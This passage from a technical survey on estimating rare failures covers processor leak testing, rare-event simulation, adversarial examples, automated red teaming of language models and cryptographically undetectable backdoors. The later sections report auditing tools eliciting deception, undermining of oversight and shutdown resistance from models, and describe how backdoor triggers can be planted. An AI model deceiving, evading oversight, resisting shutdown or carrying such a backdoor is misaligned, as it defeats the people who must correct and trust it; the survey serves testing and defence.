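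BOOM, which executes instructions out of order, violated ARCH-SEQ every time. Over 100 runs, the best guided version needed a median of 279 tests to find its first leak, compared with 338.5 for a version that ignored coverage. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.187), although Geier and colleagues conclude that greater coverage leads to faster discovery. The guided version was significantly faster only when compared with an unguided version that had a much smaller pool of tests. There is stronger evidence that guidance improves coverage, since it roughly doubled the number of patterns covered on Rocket.

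### Proving that a processor complies

A formal proof establishes the compliance condition for every program, every pair of inputs and every starting state. Reineke uses a toy processor that can load a constant in one cycle and divide two numbers in 32 cycles. If the divisor is 0 or 1, the division takes one cycle. The attacker sees when each instruction finishes, and the contract exposes the divisor of every division.

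We can prove by induction that this processor complies. Suppose two runs of a program have the same contract trace and have been in step so far. If the next instruction loads a constant, it takes one cycle in both runs. If it is a division, the divisors are equal because the contract traces are equal, so it takes the same time in both runs, either one cycle or 32. The runs are therefore still in step after each instruction.

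The processor would violate a contract that exposed only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 is faster than dividing 0 by 42. A tester picking 32-bit divisors at random would need about two billion attempts on average to draw a 0 or a 1, but an attempted proof would fail at this case.

For real designs, software searches for a relation between the two runs that holds at the start, continues to hold after every clock cycle and guarantees that the attacker sees no difference. According to Reineke, the tool LeaVe has found such relations for three small open-source RISC-V processors (DarkRISCV, Sodor-2 and Ibex). Another method, Contract Shadow Logic, has verified Sodor-2 and a simple out-of-order processor. LeaVe's proofs concern the instructions as the processor executes them. To draw conclusions from the official instruction set, engineers also have to prove that the processor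 computes the right results.

Current methods can't handle large commercial processors, because searching so many interacting parts takes too much computation. Fu and colleagues report that Pensieve, a tool for checking models of Spectre defences, needs several hours to cover programs that run for up to nine clock cycles. The tool VeloCT can handle BOOM, but it proves only which instructions can safely process secrets. Its list leaves out all branches and memory accesses, even those that use only public data.

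Intel and AMD also keep their designs secret, so outside researchers can't prove anything about them. Reineke thinks commercial processors are probably too complex for even their own designers to verify with current methods. He suggests designing processors around a contract from the start, but there is no established method for this yet.

### Leaks outside the contract

Even a proof covers only what the contract and the model of the attacker's observations include. Every processor would comply with a contract that exposed everything, but that contract would be useless. A proof about instruction timing does not rule out a leak through power consumption, so Ibex needed a separate proof for that channel.

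Tests can also miss leaks that their measurements don't capture. Revizor measures only the first-level data cache. Oleksenko and colleagues argue that this is enough for all known speculative leaks, which are visible through more than one channel, but they concede that future leaks may be different. Fu and colleagues found that, on an unprotected processor, AMuLeT's default trace caught about 80% of the violating test cases found with any of four kinds of trace. Recording the order of all memory accesses caught 92%, but it made testing almost nine times slower, and a real attacker might not be able to exploit all of the additional violations.

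Random tests also can't reveal leaks that depend on conditions the tests never create. The random programs in the original Revizor experiments contained no indirect branches, so they couldn't have revealed Spectre variant 2. Revizor also turns off interrupts to reduce noise, so it can't reveal the TONTOU attack, which depends on them.

Even within those limits, finding a violation depends partly on luck. Oleksenko and colleagues used Revizor to test Skylake for 24 hours against a contract that permits the leaks of Spectre variant 4, and found no violation. When an anonymous reviewer repeated the experiment, Revizor found one. It was a new variant of the same flaw, though Intel's existing patch blocked it.

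Processor makers have begun to publish guarantees that resemble parts of a contract. Arm and Intel offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has a similar standard. But these guarantees don't rule out timing differences caused by speculation, and Reineke considers expressing them as exact contracts an open problem. Researchers who test commercial processors therefore still have to choose the contract themselves, and a manufacturer can respond to a reported violation by saying it never promised to prevent that leak.

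## Simulation methods for estimating very small probabilities

Engineers who can't prove that a system never fails can still try to measure how often it does. The simplest way is plain sampling, also called direct Monte Carlo, in which they simulate the system on n random inputs and divide the number of failures by n. If the failure probability is p, the relative error of this estimate (its standard deviation divided by p) is

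√((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

If each run fails with probability p, the expected number of failures in n runs is np. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. When p is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs, or just over three years at one run per second. By the rule of three, 3 million runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, but estimating p takes more than 30 times as many.

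One great advantage of plain sampling is that its accuracy doesn't depend on how many random quantities each run involves (Zuev, 2015, *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*). A simulated earthquake can have a thousand, because the shaking varies from moment to moment, and that is too many for a method that tries every combination of values on a grid. Engineers therefore often use plain sampling to check the faster methods.

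### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then reweights the results to estimate the failure probability under the original distribution. Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the original distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal distribution, the one from which the tester actually draws. The failure probability is the sum of f(x) over all failing inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) gives

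p = sum over failing x of q(x) × f(x)/q(x)

The ratio w(x) = f(x)/q(x) is the weight of x. The right-hand side is the average weight under the proposal q, with passing inputs counted as zero. To estimate it, the tester draws n inputs from q, runs them, adds up the weights of those that fail, and divides by n. This estimate is unbiased, meaning its expected value is p, as long as q gives a positive probability to every failing input that can occur under f.

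The ideal proposal draws only failing inputs, in proportion to their original probabilities, so that q(x) = f(x)/p. Every run then fails with a weight of exactly p, so a single run is enough to estimate p without error. Nobody can construct this proposal without already knowing p and the failure region, but a good proposal should resemble it.

Suppose a system receives 20 random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and fails only if all 20 are 1. The failure probability is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. A tester uses a proposal in which each bit is 1 with probability 0.9. About 12% of runs now fail, and each failure has weight (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 0.00000784. In 720 runs the tester expects about 88 failures, which give an estimate of 88 × 0.00000784/720, or 0.00000096. The relative error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need roughly 100 million runs to match it.

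Now suppose the system also fails when at most two of the bits are 1. There are 211 such inputs, so the true failure probability is 212 in 2²⁰, or about one in 5,000. Under the proposal, one of these inputs turns up about once in 6 quadrillion runs. The tester will again see about 88 failures and report one in a million with an error of 10%, although the true figure is 212 times higher. The margin of error does not reflect the missed failures, because the tester calculates it from the observed ones. The estimate is still mathematically unbiased, since a missed input has a weight of over a trillion on the extremely rare occasion when it does appear, but this does not help someone who runs the test only once.

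In this example, 50,000 plain runs would have produced about ten failures and exposed the mistake. A tester can guard against such mistakes by drawing some inputs from the original distribution, but would need about 5,000 of these draws to expect even one failure of the second kind. This safeguard therefore brings back some of the extra runs that plain sampling requires.

### Choosing a proposal with the cross-entropy method

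The cross-entropy method looks for a good proposal automatically. The tester picks a family of distributions with a few adjustable parameters, and a severity score that measures how close each run came to failure. The method then works in rounds:

1. Draw inputs from the current proposal, starting with the original distribution, and run the system on them.
2. Keep the most severe 10% of the runs.
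3. Adjust the parameters to fit these runs, weighting each by f(x)/q(x) so that inputs which are more likely in reality count for more.
4. Repeat until at least 10% of the runs are real failures, then fit the proposal to those failures and use it for importance sampling.

The fitting step chooses the member of the family that is closest in cross-entropy to the ideal proposal for the current severity level. For the 20 bits, the parameter is the probability that a bit is 1, and the severity score is the number of 1s. With large samples, the parameter rises from 0.5 to about 0.68, 0.81, 0.91 and finally 1. The last proposal always produces 20 ones, which is ideal for the first kind of failure. But it gives the second kind zero probability, so the estimate becomes biased. The method improves the proposal only toward higher severity scores.

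### Subset simulation

Au and Beck (2001), in *Estimation of Small Failure Probabilities in High Dimensions by Subset Simulation*, estimated a tiny probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities of increasingly severe events. This method, subset simulation, avoids having to choose a proposal for the whole failure region. For example, suppose a building fails if its roof moves by more than 50 centimetres. The probability of failure is the probability that the roof moves more than 10 centimetres, times the probability that it moves more than 20 given that it moved more than 10, and so on up to 50.

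The algorithm sets the intermediate thresholds as it goes:

1. Draw 1,000 inputs from the original distribution, run the system on each, and rank the runs by severity.
2. Set the first threshold just below the 100th most severe run. The estimated probability of exceeding it is 0.1.
3. Use those 100 inputs as seeds. Change each seed slightly at random, nine times in succession, to produce 900 new inputs that also exceed the threshold.
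4. Rank all 1,000 inputs, set the next threshold in the same way, and repeat.
5. Stop when at least 100 of the 1,000 inputs are real failures. Multiply the share of failures by 0.1 for each threshold passed.

In step 3, the new inputs must follow the original distribution, restricted to inputs above the threshold. The algorithm generates them with a Markov chain, a sequence in which each input depends on the one before. It proposes a small change to each random quantity in turn. If the new value is at least as probable as the old one, the algorithm accepts it, and if the new value is half as probable, the algorithm accepts it half the time. It then runs the system on the combined result. If the run falls below the threshold, the chain repeats its previous input instead. The algorithm treats the quantities separately because the standard version, which accepts or rejects all the changes together,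 produces very highly correlated inputs when there are many quantities (Zuev, Beck and colleagues, 2011, *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities*).

To estimate a probability of one in a million, the algorithm needs six levels with a conditional probability of 0.1 each. If the 1,000 inputs at each level were independent, the squared relative error at one level would be 0.9/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The squared errors of independent levels add up to 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, and the square root of this is a relative error of 23%. This takes about 6,000 runs, or 5,500 if the tester doesn't rerun the seeds. Plain sampling would need about 18.5 million runs for the same accuracy.

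However, the inputs are not independent. Small changes produce inputs that closely resemble each other, and large changes often fall below the threshold, so the chain repeats its current input. The usual error formula multiplies the squared error at each level by 1 + γ, where γ measures the correlation within the chains. *Estimation of Failure Probabilities via Local Subset Approximations* (2020) notes that γ is zero at the first level because those draws are independent. If γ is 3 at the other five levels, the relative error rises from 23% to 43%, and the tester needs 3.5 times as many runs to bring it back to 23%. That is still about a thousand times fewer runs than plain sampling needs. Errors at different levels can also be correlated, because each level starts from inputs found at the previous one.

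In one of Zuev's examples, the true failure probability is one in 10 billion. Subset simulation estimated it at 1.58 in 10 billion using 9,100 runs. That is 58% too high, which would be poor for a common event, but plain sampling with 9,100 runs would almost certainly have shown no failures.

In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) ran subset simulation 500 times on one problem and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, while their logarithms were approximately normally distributed. He therefore objected to confidence intervals based on the estimates' mean and standard deviation. If the relative error exceeds 50%, the usual interval of two standard deviations either side of the estimate includes negative probabilities. Choosing the thresholds from the same runs also makes the estimate slightly too high on average, although *An energy-based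 model approach to rare event probability estimation* (2023) notes that this bias shrinks with more samples per level.

### Searching for the likeliest mid-air collision

Engineers sometimes want to know how a failure would most probably happen. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) searched for the most likely path to failure in prototypes of ACAS X, a system then under development for the US Federal Aviation Administration. ACAS X tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

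The researchers had no access to the internal state of ACAS X, so they placed it in a flight simulator and controlled only the simulator's random numbers. These determined how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. A reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards by trial and error, chose the random numbers for each second of flight. It received:

- a reward if the run ended in a near-collision
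- otherwise, a penalty equal to the closest distance between the aircraft
- at every step, the logarithm of the probability of what the pilots had just done

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so once the program had found a near-collision, it could improve its score only by finding a more probable one. The distance penalty helped guide the program to a near-collision because the penalty was smaller for a miss of 600 feet than for a miss of 2,000 feet.

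Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 simulated flights for each, and found near-collisions in 18. Plain sampling with the same computing time found none. Their search also found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters between three aircraft. In several cases, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so an instruction to climb sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, conflicting messages between the systems led all three aircraft to hold the same vertical speed while they converged. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

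The researchers also used a form of differential testing to search for encounters that only one of two systems, ACAS X and its predecessor TCAS, would handle badly. From 2,700 starting positions, they found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed.

The 18% is the search's success rate, which is far higher than the risk in flight. In nearly 6 million simulated encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near-collision probability of about 0.017% per encounter. The total failure probability may also be much higher than the probability of the most likely path, because it includes many less likely paths. When the search found no near-collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether one was impossible or the program had missed it.

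### Accelerated tests of automated vehicles

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used importance sampling to reduce the test mileage that Kalra and Paddock had calculated for self-driving cars. They simulated traffic based on records of real driving and trained a neural network to control the cars around the one under test. These cars drive normally most of the time, but at selected moments the network makes one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in. Each test is weighted by the product, over all time steps, of the normal probability of each manoeuvre divided by the probability the network gave it.

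Training such a network is difficult because almost nothing in ordinary traffic affects whether a crash happens. The researchers therefore discarded every moment when a crash was not realistically possible and joined the rest, which is the "dense" part of the method. In one comparison, this removed 99.3% of the time steps, and the network then learned to cause crashes, while a network trained on all the data did not.

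In their basic experiment, a simulated car drove 400 metres on a two-lane highway. It crashed in 1.58 tests per 10 million in normal traffic and 3.2 per 1,000 in the adversarial traffic, about 20,000 times as often. After reweighting, the two crash rates agreed. The researchers counted how many tests it took to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in adversarial traffic | Acceleration |
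| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Highway track, real car | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Urban track, real car | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

On the tracks, a real car drove among virtual vehicles. The first row has the strongest evidence, because Feng and colleagues also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic to check the result. Those tests included only about 37 crashes, however, so the check could miss an error of 10% or 20%. Nobody drove 25 million tests in normal traffic to check the track results, and an estimate from 156 tests would not reveal a type of crash that the network had failed to learn. The acceleration figures also exclude the simulations used for training, although the researchers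 reused one trained network to test a second driving system and still needed about 1,000 times fewer tests.

In one experiment, Feng and colleagues trained the network on the manoeuvres it was currently choosing. Crashes became much more frequent during training, an apparent improvement, but the resulting proposal underestimated the true crash rate. They avoided the underestimate by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed way of choosing manoeuvres.

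### Dependence on the simulator and the distribution

Even an unbiased estimate describes only the simulated system. In the ACAS X simulator, the sensors had no noise and pilots always obeyed after a fixed delay, so the search could not find failures caused by a bad reading or a disobedient pilot. The simulator also left out the early traffic alerts that real pilots receive, so Lee and colleagues thought some of the sudden manoeuvres it produced were even rarer than their model predicted. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout but not the weather, so their crash rates don't include crashes caused by poor braking in heavy rain.

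The original distribution matters just as much, and its extremes are hard to know. Breitung describes a random quantity that follows a normal distribution up to 3.5 and has a heavier tail beyond that. Only about one observation in 4,300 exceeds 3.5, so a few hundred measurements would probably not distinguish it from a normal distribution. Yet it exceeds 5 about 75 times as often as a normal variable would. If the system fails above 5, a tester who assumes the normal distribution will underestimate the failure probability by that factor, however many simulations they run.

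### Misleading scores and failures without warning

Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method both assume that the severity score rises on the way to failure. Breitung constructed cases in which a rising score leads the search in the wrong direction. In one, a system has two independent loads, each with a standard normal distribution, and fails if the first exceeds 4 or the second exceeds 5. The first failure is about 110 times as likely. But at moderate loads, the score responds strongly to the second load and only weakly to the first until the first load passes 3.5. In Breitung's simulation, the inputs moved towards the second failure. A run that finds only this failure would estimate the probability of failure at about 3 in 10 million, when the true probability is about 3 in 100,000.

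*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to handle systems with several separate failure regions. The method still approaches failure through a series of thresholds on a performance score, so it also needs a score that starts to worsen before the system fails.

Some failures give no warning. The faulty hash function from the first section fails only at −2³¹, and an input one step away passes just like any other. If the tester's only score is whether the function passed, all 1,000 inputs at the first level of subset simulation will almost certainly tie. The algorithm must then pick 100 of them arbitrarily, so the next level is no closer to failure than the first.

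Each passing run rules out one input and gives no information about the others, so a cleverer algorithm would not help. The tester needs information from elsewhere, such as the source code.

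## Searching trained models for inputs that make them fail

Neural networks are usually easier to search than the faulty hash function because a network's output tends to change gradually with its input. A network computes its output using numerical weights learned in training. An image classifier, for example, gives every possible label a score, and a tester who has the weights can calculate which change to each pixel would lower the correct label's score fastest. By following these calculations, the tester can find failures that random tests almost never hit.

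### How average accuracy and worst-case behaviour separate

An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model fail, often by slightly changing one that the model handles correctly. For instance, a classifier may recognise a panda in a photograph but name a different animal after a change that a person can't see.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two properties of a classifier. Corruption robustness is the probability that it correctly classifies a randomly corrupted image, such as one with noise in every pixel. Adversarial robustness is the probability that an ordinary image has no misclassified input within a chosen distance. Corruption robustness is an average, so it depends on how likely a random draw is to be misclassified, while adversarial robustness depends on how close the nearest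 misclassified input is.

These can differ enormously when an image has many values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 150,528. Gaussian noise changes each value by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares, and each square averages σ², so a typical noise vector has length

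√150,528 × σ ≈ 388σ

Now suppose that a flat boundary separates the images the model gets right from those it gets wrong, as in a linear model. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many values the image has. If noisy copies fail with probability μ, the boundary is therefore at distance

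d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. For an error rate of one in a million, d is 4.75σ.

A typical noise vector is about 82 times as long as the smallest change that causes an error, yet only one in a million causes one, because the noise is spread over 150,528 directions. A directed search puts the whole change into the direction that leads most quickly to an error. Spread evenly over the image, this change alters each value by only 1.2% of σ, the standard deviation of the noise. In a linear model, the search finds the change with a single calculation, while random testing needs a million noisy copies on average to find an error.

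Lowering the error rate moves the boundary surprisingly little. At an error rate of 1%, the boundary is 2.33σ away. Making errors 10,000 times rarer only roughly doubles that distance, and at an error rate of one in a billion, the boundary is only 6σ away.

Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which 1% of noisy copies were misclassified, then used a gradient-based search to look for the nearest error. Most errors were about as far away as a flat boundary would predict. In one example, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts such an error at distance 0.246 from the original image, and the search found one at 0.189. The typical noise vector had a length of about 31. A search for any wrong label found an error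 at 0.024.

A theorem covers boundaries of every shape, but only for the noisy copies; the evidence for the original images is experimental. If the fraction of copies that fail, μ, is less than half, then at least half of the copies are within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This distance is greatest when the boundary is flat.

### Whether tiny changes are a realistic threat

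Someone who wants to get a banned picture past a filter has no reason to keep the changes invisible. They can crop the picture, add a border or try a different picture. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) noted in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that many researchers had already questioned the practical value of protecting models against tiny changes.

Later evidence partly supports this objection. Kindermans and Staats studied a controlled visual task in *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) and found adversarial errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Ordinary test errors were mostly close to the true boundary between two classes, where people also find the task harder. Restricting the search to images that could really occur in the task removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest looked like ordinary mistakes on hard cases. A system that receives only natural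 images would therefore rarely make most adversarial errors.

Ford and colleagues reply that the nearby errors reflect a weakness that matters even without an attacker. If the model fails on some noisy images, it is already unreliable in ordinary conditions and can't be secure against someone who picks the conditions. One of their classifiers was 57% accurate on images with heavy noise. Saving the same images as compressed JPEG files, a change a person can hardly see, reduced this to 10%, and nobody had searched for that failure. This is a good argument for also testing with realistic corruptions, which Ford and colleagues recommend, but it doesn't show that a defence against tiny changes will help with realistic ones.

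### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind avoided the problem by searching only among situations that the agent could meet in its normal environment. They tested agents on two simulated tasks that were standard at the time. In one, the agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, the agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and it failed if the body fell over.

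A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes after training on 300,000. Subset simulation and the cross-entropy method would have been little help, because the only signal was whether the agent had failed. Learning from the finished agent's own failures would have taken far more than 300,000 further episodes. The researchers instead used records from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell much more often:

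1. During training, they recorded each starting condition, how far training had progressed and whether the agent failed.
2. They trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. To find a failure in the finished agent, they drew many ordinary starting conditions, ran the one with the highest predicted probability, and repeated this until the agent failed.

The predictor was also used for importance sampling. Because the same start can lead to a failure in one run and not in another, the best proposal distribution multiplies each start's original probability by the square root of its failure probability. The table shows the median number of episodes needed to find a failure and the number needed to estimate the failure probability to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

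| Task | Goal | Random testing | With the predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | Find one failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving | Estimate the failure probability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | Find one failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid | Estimate the failure probability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Finding a humanoid failure took six minutes, or 76 minutes including training the predictor, instead of 77 hours. The speedup is smaller when estimating the failure rate, because the estimate has to cover every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first.

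The method assumes that earlier agents fail in similar situations to the finished one. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a failure probability equal to the situation's difficulty multiplied by the agent's weakness. An agent that fails 1,000 times as often then provides 1,000 times as many examples of hard situations. If the finished agent has developed a new kind of failure, the predictor may rate the situations that cause it as safe, and the estimate will usually be too low. The assumption held well enough in these two tasks, since the estimates agreed with the results of millions of random episodes.

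The researchers also reran the starting conditions under which the agent had failed during training. This often found failures for the humanoid, but one agent had learned to handle all of those conditions and still fell under others.

Five years later, Feng and colleagues used a similar combination of learned search and reweighting to test self-driving cars. The programs that search for failures in language models are now usually language models themselves.

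### Language models that test language models

Red teaming is a search, by people or programs, for inputs that make a model misbehave. Testers can't change text by tiny amounts as they can with pixels, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with their length. Automated red teaming of language models therefore usually uses a second language model to write the prompts.

**Investigator agents.** *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes investigators, which are models trained to find prompts that produce a chosen behaviour, such as a particular false claim. The researchers first use supervised training to teach a model to produce a prompt from a given response. They then use reinforcement learning to make the prompts more likely to elicit the behaviour, and further training to make them more varied. Another language model, called the judge,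 serves as the test oracle and checks whether the response contains the behaviour. In one experiment, an investigator with only supervised training had a success rate of 0.755.

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an auditing tool in which an AI agent holds whole conversations with the model under test, based on short seed instructions from a person. The agent can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else, or write the beginning of the model's reply. In tests of 14 leading models with 111 seed instructions, the tool elicited deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and measures to make tests more realistic.

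**Bloom.** Once testers have found a behaviour, they can use *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) to measure how readily different models show it. The tester writes a description of the behaviour, and a language model turns it into detailed scenarios. Another model then plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 10, and the elicitation rate is the share scoring at least 7.

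Gupta and colleagues applied Bloom to 16 models and four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran 300 conversations for each model and behaviour. In a separate test of whether models favour themselves when judging, Bloom ranked four Claude models in the same order as Anthropic's earlier evaluation did.

Nobody knows the true rate of these behaviours, so Gupta and colleagues also tested Bloom on models they had instructed to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the original for nine of ten odd behaviours. The tenth was self-promotion, which the original model showed just as often.

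This is good evidence that Bloom can measure a behaviour once someone has described it. Discovering an unknown behaviour is harder. An earlier red-teaming agent from Anthropic found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models, so when such an agent finds nothing, there is still considerable doubt about whether the model has hidden behaviours.

### What changes from fuzzing

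Automated red teaming has the same main parts as fuzzing, but each works differently.

| Part | Fuzzing | Automated red teaming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of inputs | Random changes to sample files | Prompts or scenarios from a language model |
| Feedback | Whether the input reached new code | The judge's score or the model's replies |
| Oracle | A crash, memory error or mismatch | Usually a language model |
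| Same input again | Usually the same result | Often a different reply |

A model that writes scenarios can produce plausible situations that random changes would never create, but its tendencies determine what the search covers. One of the Bloom experiments tested a model altered to grow more cheerful over the course of a conversation. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered model scored only about one point higher than the original, but the gap was about six points when other models played the user. The elicitation rate therefore depends on all the models and settings used, and Gupta and colleagues advise reporting it with the configuration.

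Like a fuzzer's crash rate, the elicitation rate doesn't estimate how often users will see the behaviour, because the scenarios are meant to provoke it. If the behaviour appears in none of 300 conversations, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 1% on its rate, but only in scenarios that Bloom generates.

The judge is less reliable than a crash detector. On 40 conversations that people had also scored, the best judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. This is fairly good agreement, but the developers had refined the judge's instructions partly by studying that model's mistakes. GPT-5 often scored the same conversation differently when asked again. Bloom's judges also can't reliably check whether difficult code or mathematics is correct.

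Realism in tests matters partly because some models recognise when they are being tested. An auditor can make its tests more realistic by using material from real deployments. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system instructions, tool definitions and code. Their measure of how hard audits are to tell from real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%.

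### Why neural networks have no accepted measure of coverage

Unlike an ordinary program, a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions for every input, only with different numbers. A single prompt can therefore run almost all of the code but test very little of the model's behaviour.

Counting which of a network's units, called neurons, have been active may be a poor measure of how thoroughly it has been tested, because a few varied inputs may activate most of them and one neuron can contribute to many unrelated behaviours. Testers could count combinations of active neurons instead, but a thousand neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so no test suite could cover more than a negligible fraction. Most of these combinations also have no known connection to a failure.

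Tools that look inside a model can suggest where to search, but they don't show how much of the model's behaviour remains untested. *AuditBench* (2026) tests an investigator agent that has some tools for reading a model's internal activity and others for altering it to draw out hidden behaviour. Bloom can rate how varied its scenarios are, though this rating describes the inputs rather than the model.

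### Training on the failures

Adversarial training adds the failures found by a search to the training data. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022). A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. The researchers treated any injury the classifier missed as a stand-in for a catastrophe.

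Researchers attacked the classifier in three ways and retrained it after each one. First, contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand. The language model GPT-3 then produced 12,514 more by paraphrasing such examples. Finally, contractors wrote another 4,904 using a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the classifier's injury score.

The retrained classifier was harder to fool. Contractors needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. At that rate, someone with the tool could still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. Most of the contractors' later examples were borderline, but when the researchers used the tool, they found clear descriptions of injuries that the classifier let through. Examples that fooled the final classifier fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so most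 of the remaining failures had been there from the start.

On ordinary stories, each version of the classifier missed two or three of 2,447 injurious continuations. For two misses, the estimated rate is 0.08%, but the 95% upper limit is about 0.26%, so the test was too small to show whether training had reduced the failure probability. Much of the reliability also came from a very strict threshold, at which the classifier blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations. Ziegler and colleagues suggested measuring such low rates with a method closely related to subset simulation.

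Fixing one kind of failure can make another worse. Ford and colleagues found that an image classifier trained on adversarial examples handled noise and blur better than an ordinary classifier, but was less accurate on images with severely altered contrast (55.3% versus 85.7%).

Later results are more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI systems devised training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and excessive flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours and could not refine their methods over repeated attempts.

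This is fairly strong evidence that a fix can work beyond the test that prompted it. However, public benchmarks could already measure all ten failures, and benchmarks report average rates. Such a rate can drop sharply while a rare failure remains that neither the benchmark nor the audit ever triggers.

### What certified robustness guarantees

A robustness certificate is a proof that a model's answer stays the same for every change to the input in a stated set, usually all changes up to a certain size. Calculating the exact distance to the nearest error is NP-hard, according to Ford and colleagues, so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network. Most practical certificates instead prove a lower bound on that distance.

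One method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Suppose that label has probability p, greater than one half, under noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed answer can't change for any alteration shorter than

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

This is the same formula as for a flat boundary. Of all boundaries that leave a share p of the noisy copies on the right side, a flat one can be crossed with the smallest change to the image, so the distance calculated for it also holds for every other shape. If 99% of copies receive the same label, the certified distance is 2.33σ.

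Testers have to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a chosen level of confidence. If 10,000 copies all receive the same label, p is above 99.97% by the rule of three, which certifies a distance of 3.4σ. Certifying 4.75σ takes 3 million copies that all receive the same label. Testers could certify longer distances by adding more noise, but this makes the images harder to classify. In one of Ford and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on noisy images was 77.5% accurate on new images with the same noise, while an ordinary model was 95% accurate on clean images.

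The certificate doesn't cover changes outside the stated set. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and σ = 0.25, a 99% share certifies changes up to length 0.58. Brightening every value of a 150,528-value image by 0.01 is a change of length 3.9, which is outside the certificate even though hardly anyone would notice it. The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the original answer was right. For a language model, a harmful prompt may not resemble any harmless one, so a guarantee about small changes to known prompts doesn't cover most attacks.

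### Planted triggers that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone builds into a model. The model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. A dishonest company could add a backdoor, then charge applicants to learn which tiny change to the requested amount guarantees approval.

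Their first method works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered model checks whether some inconspicuous part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest. If so, it gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise, it gives the original model's answer.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an efficient tester who can only submit inputs can't find one that makes the altered model behave differently from the original. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help, because each signature is valid only for its own input. If a random signature is valid with probability 1 in 2¹²⁸, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average to find a trigger.

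Someone who inspects the model's code might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues' second method resists even this inspection. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Distinguishing the resulting model from a normally trained one would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. The proof covers only particular training methods that produce simple networks and doesn't extend to those behind current language models.

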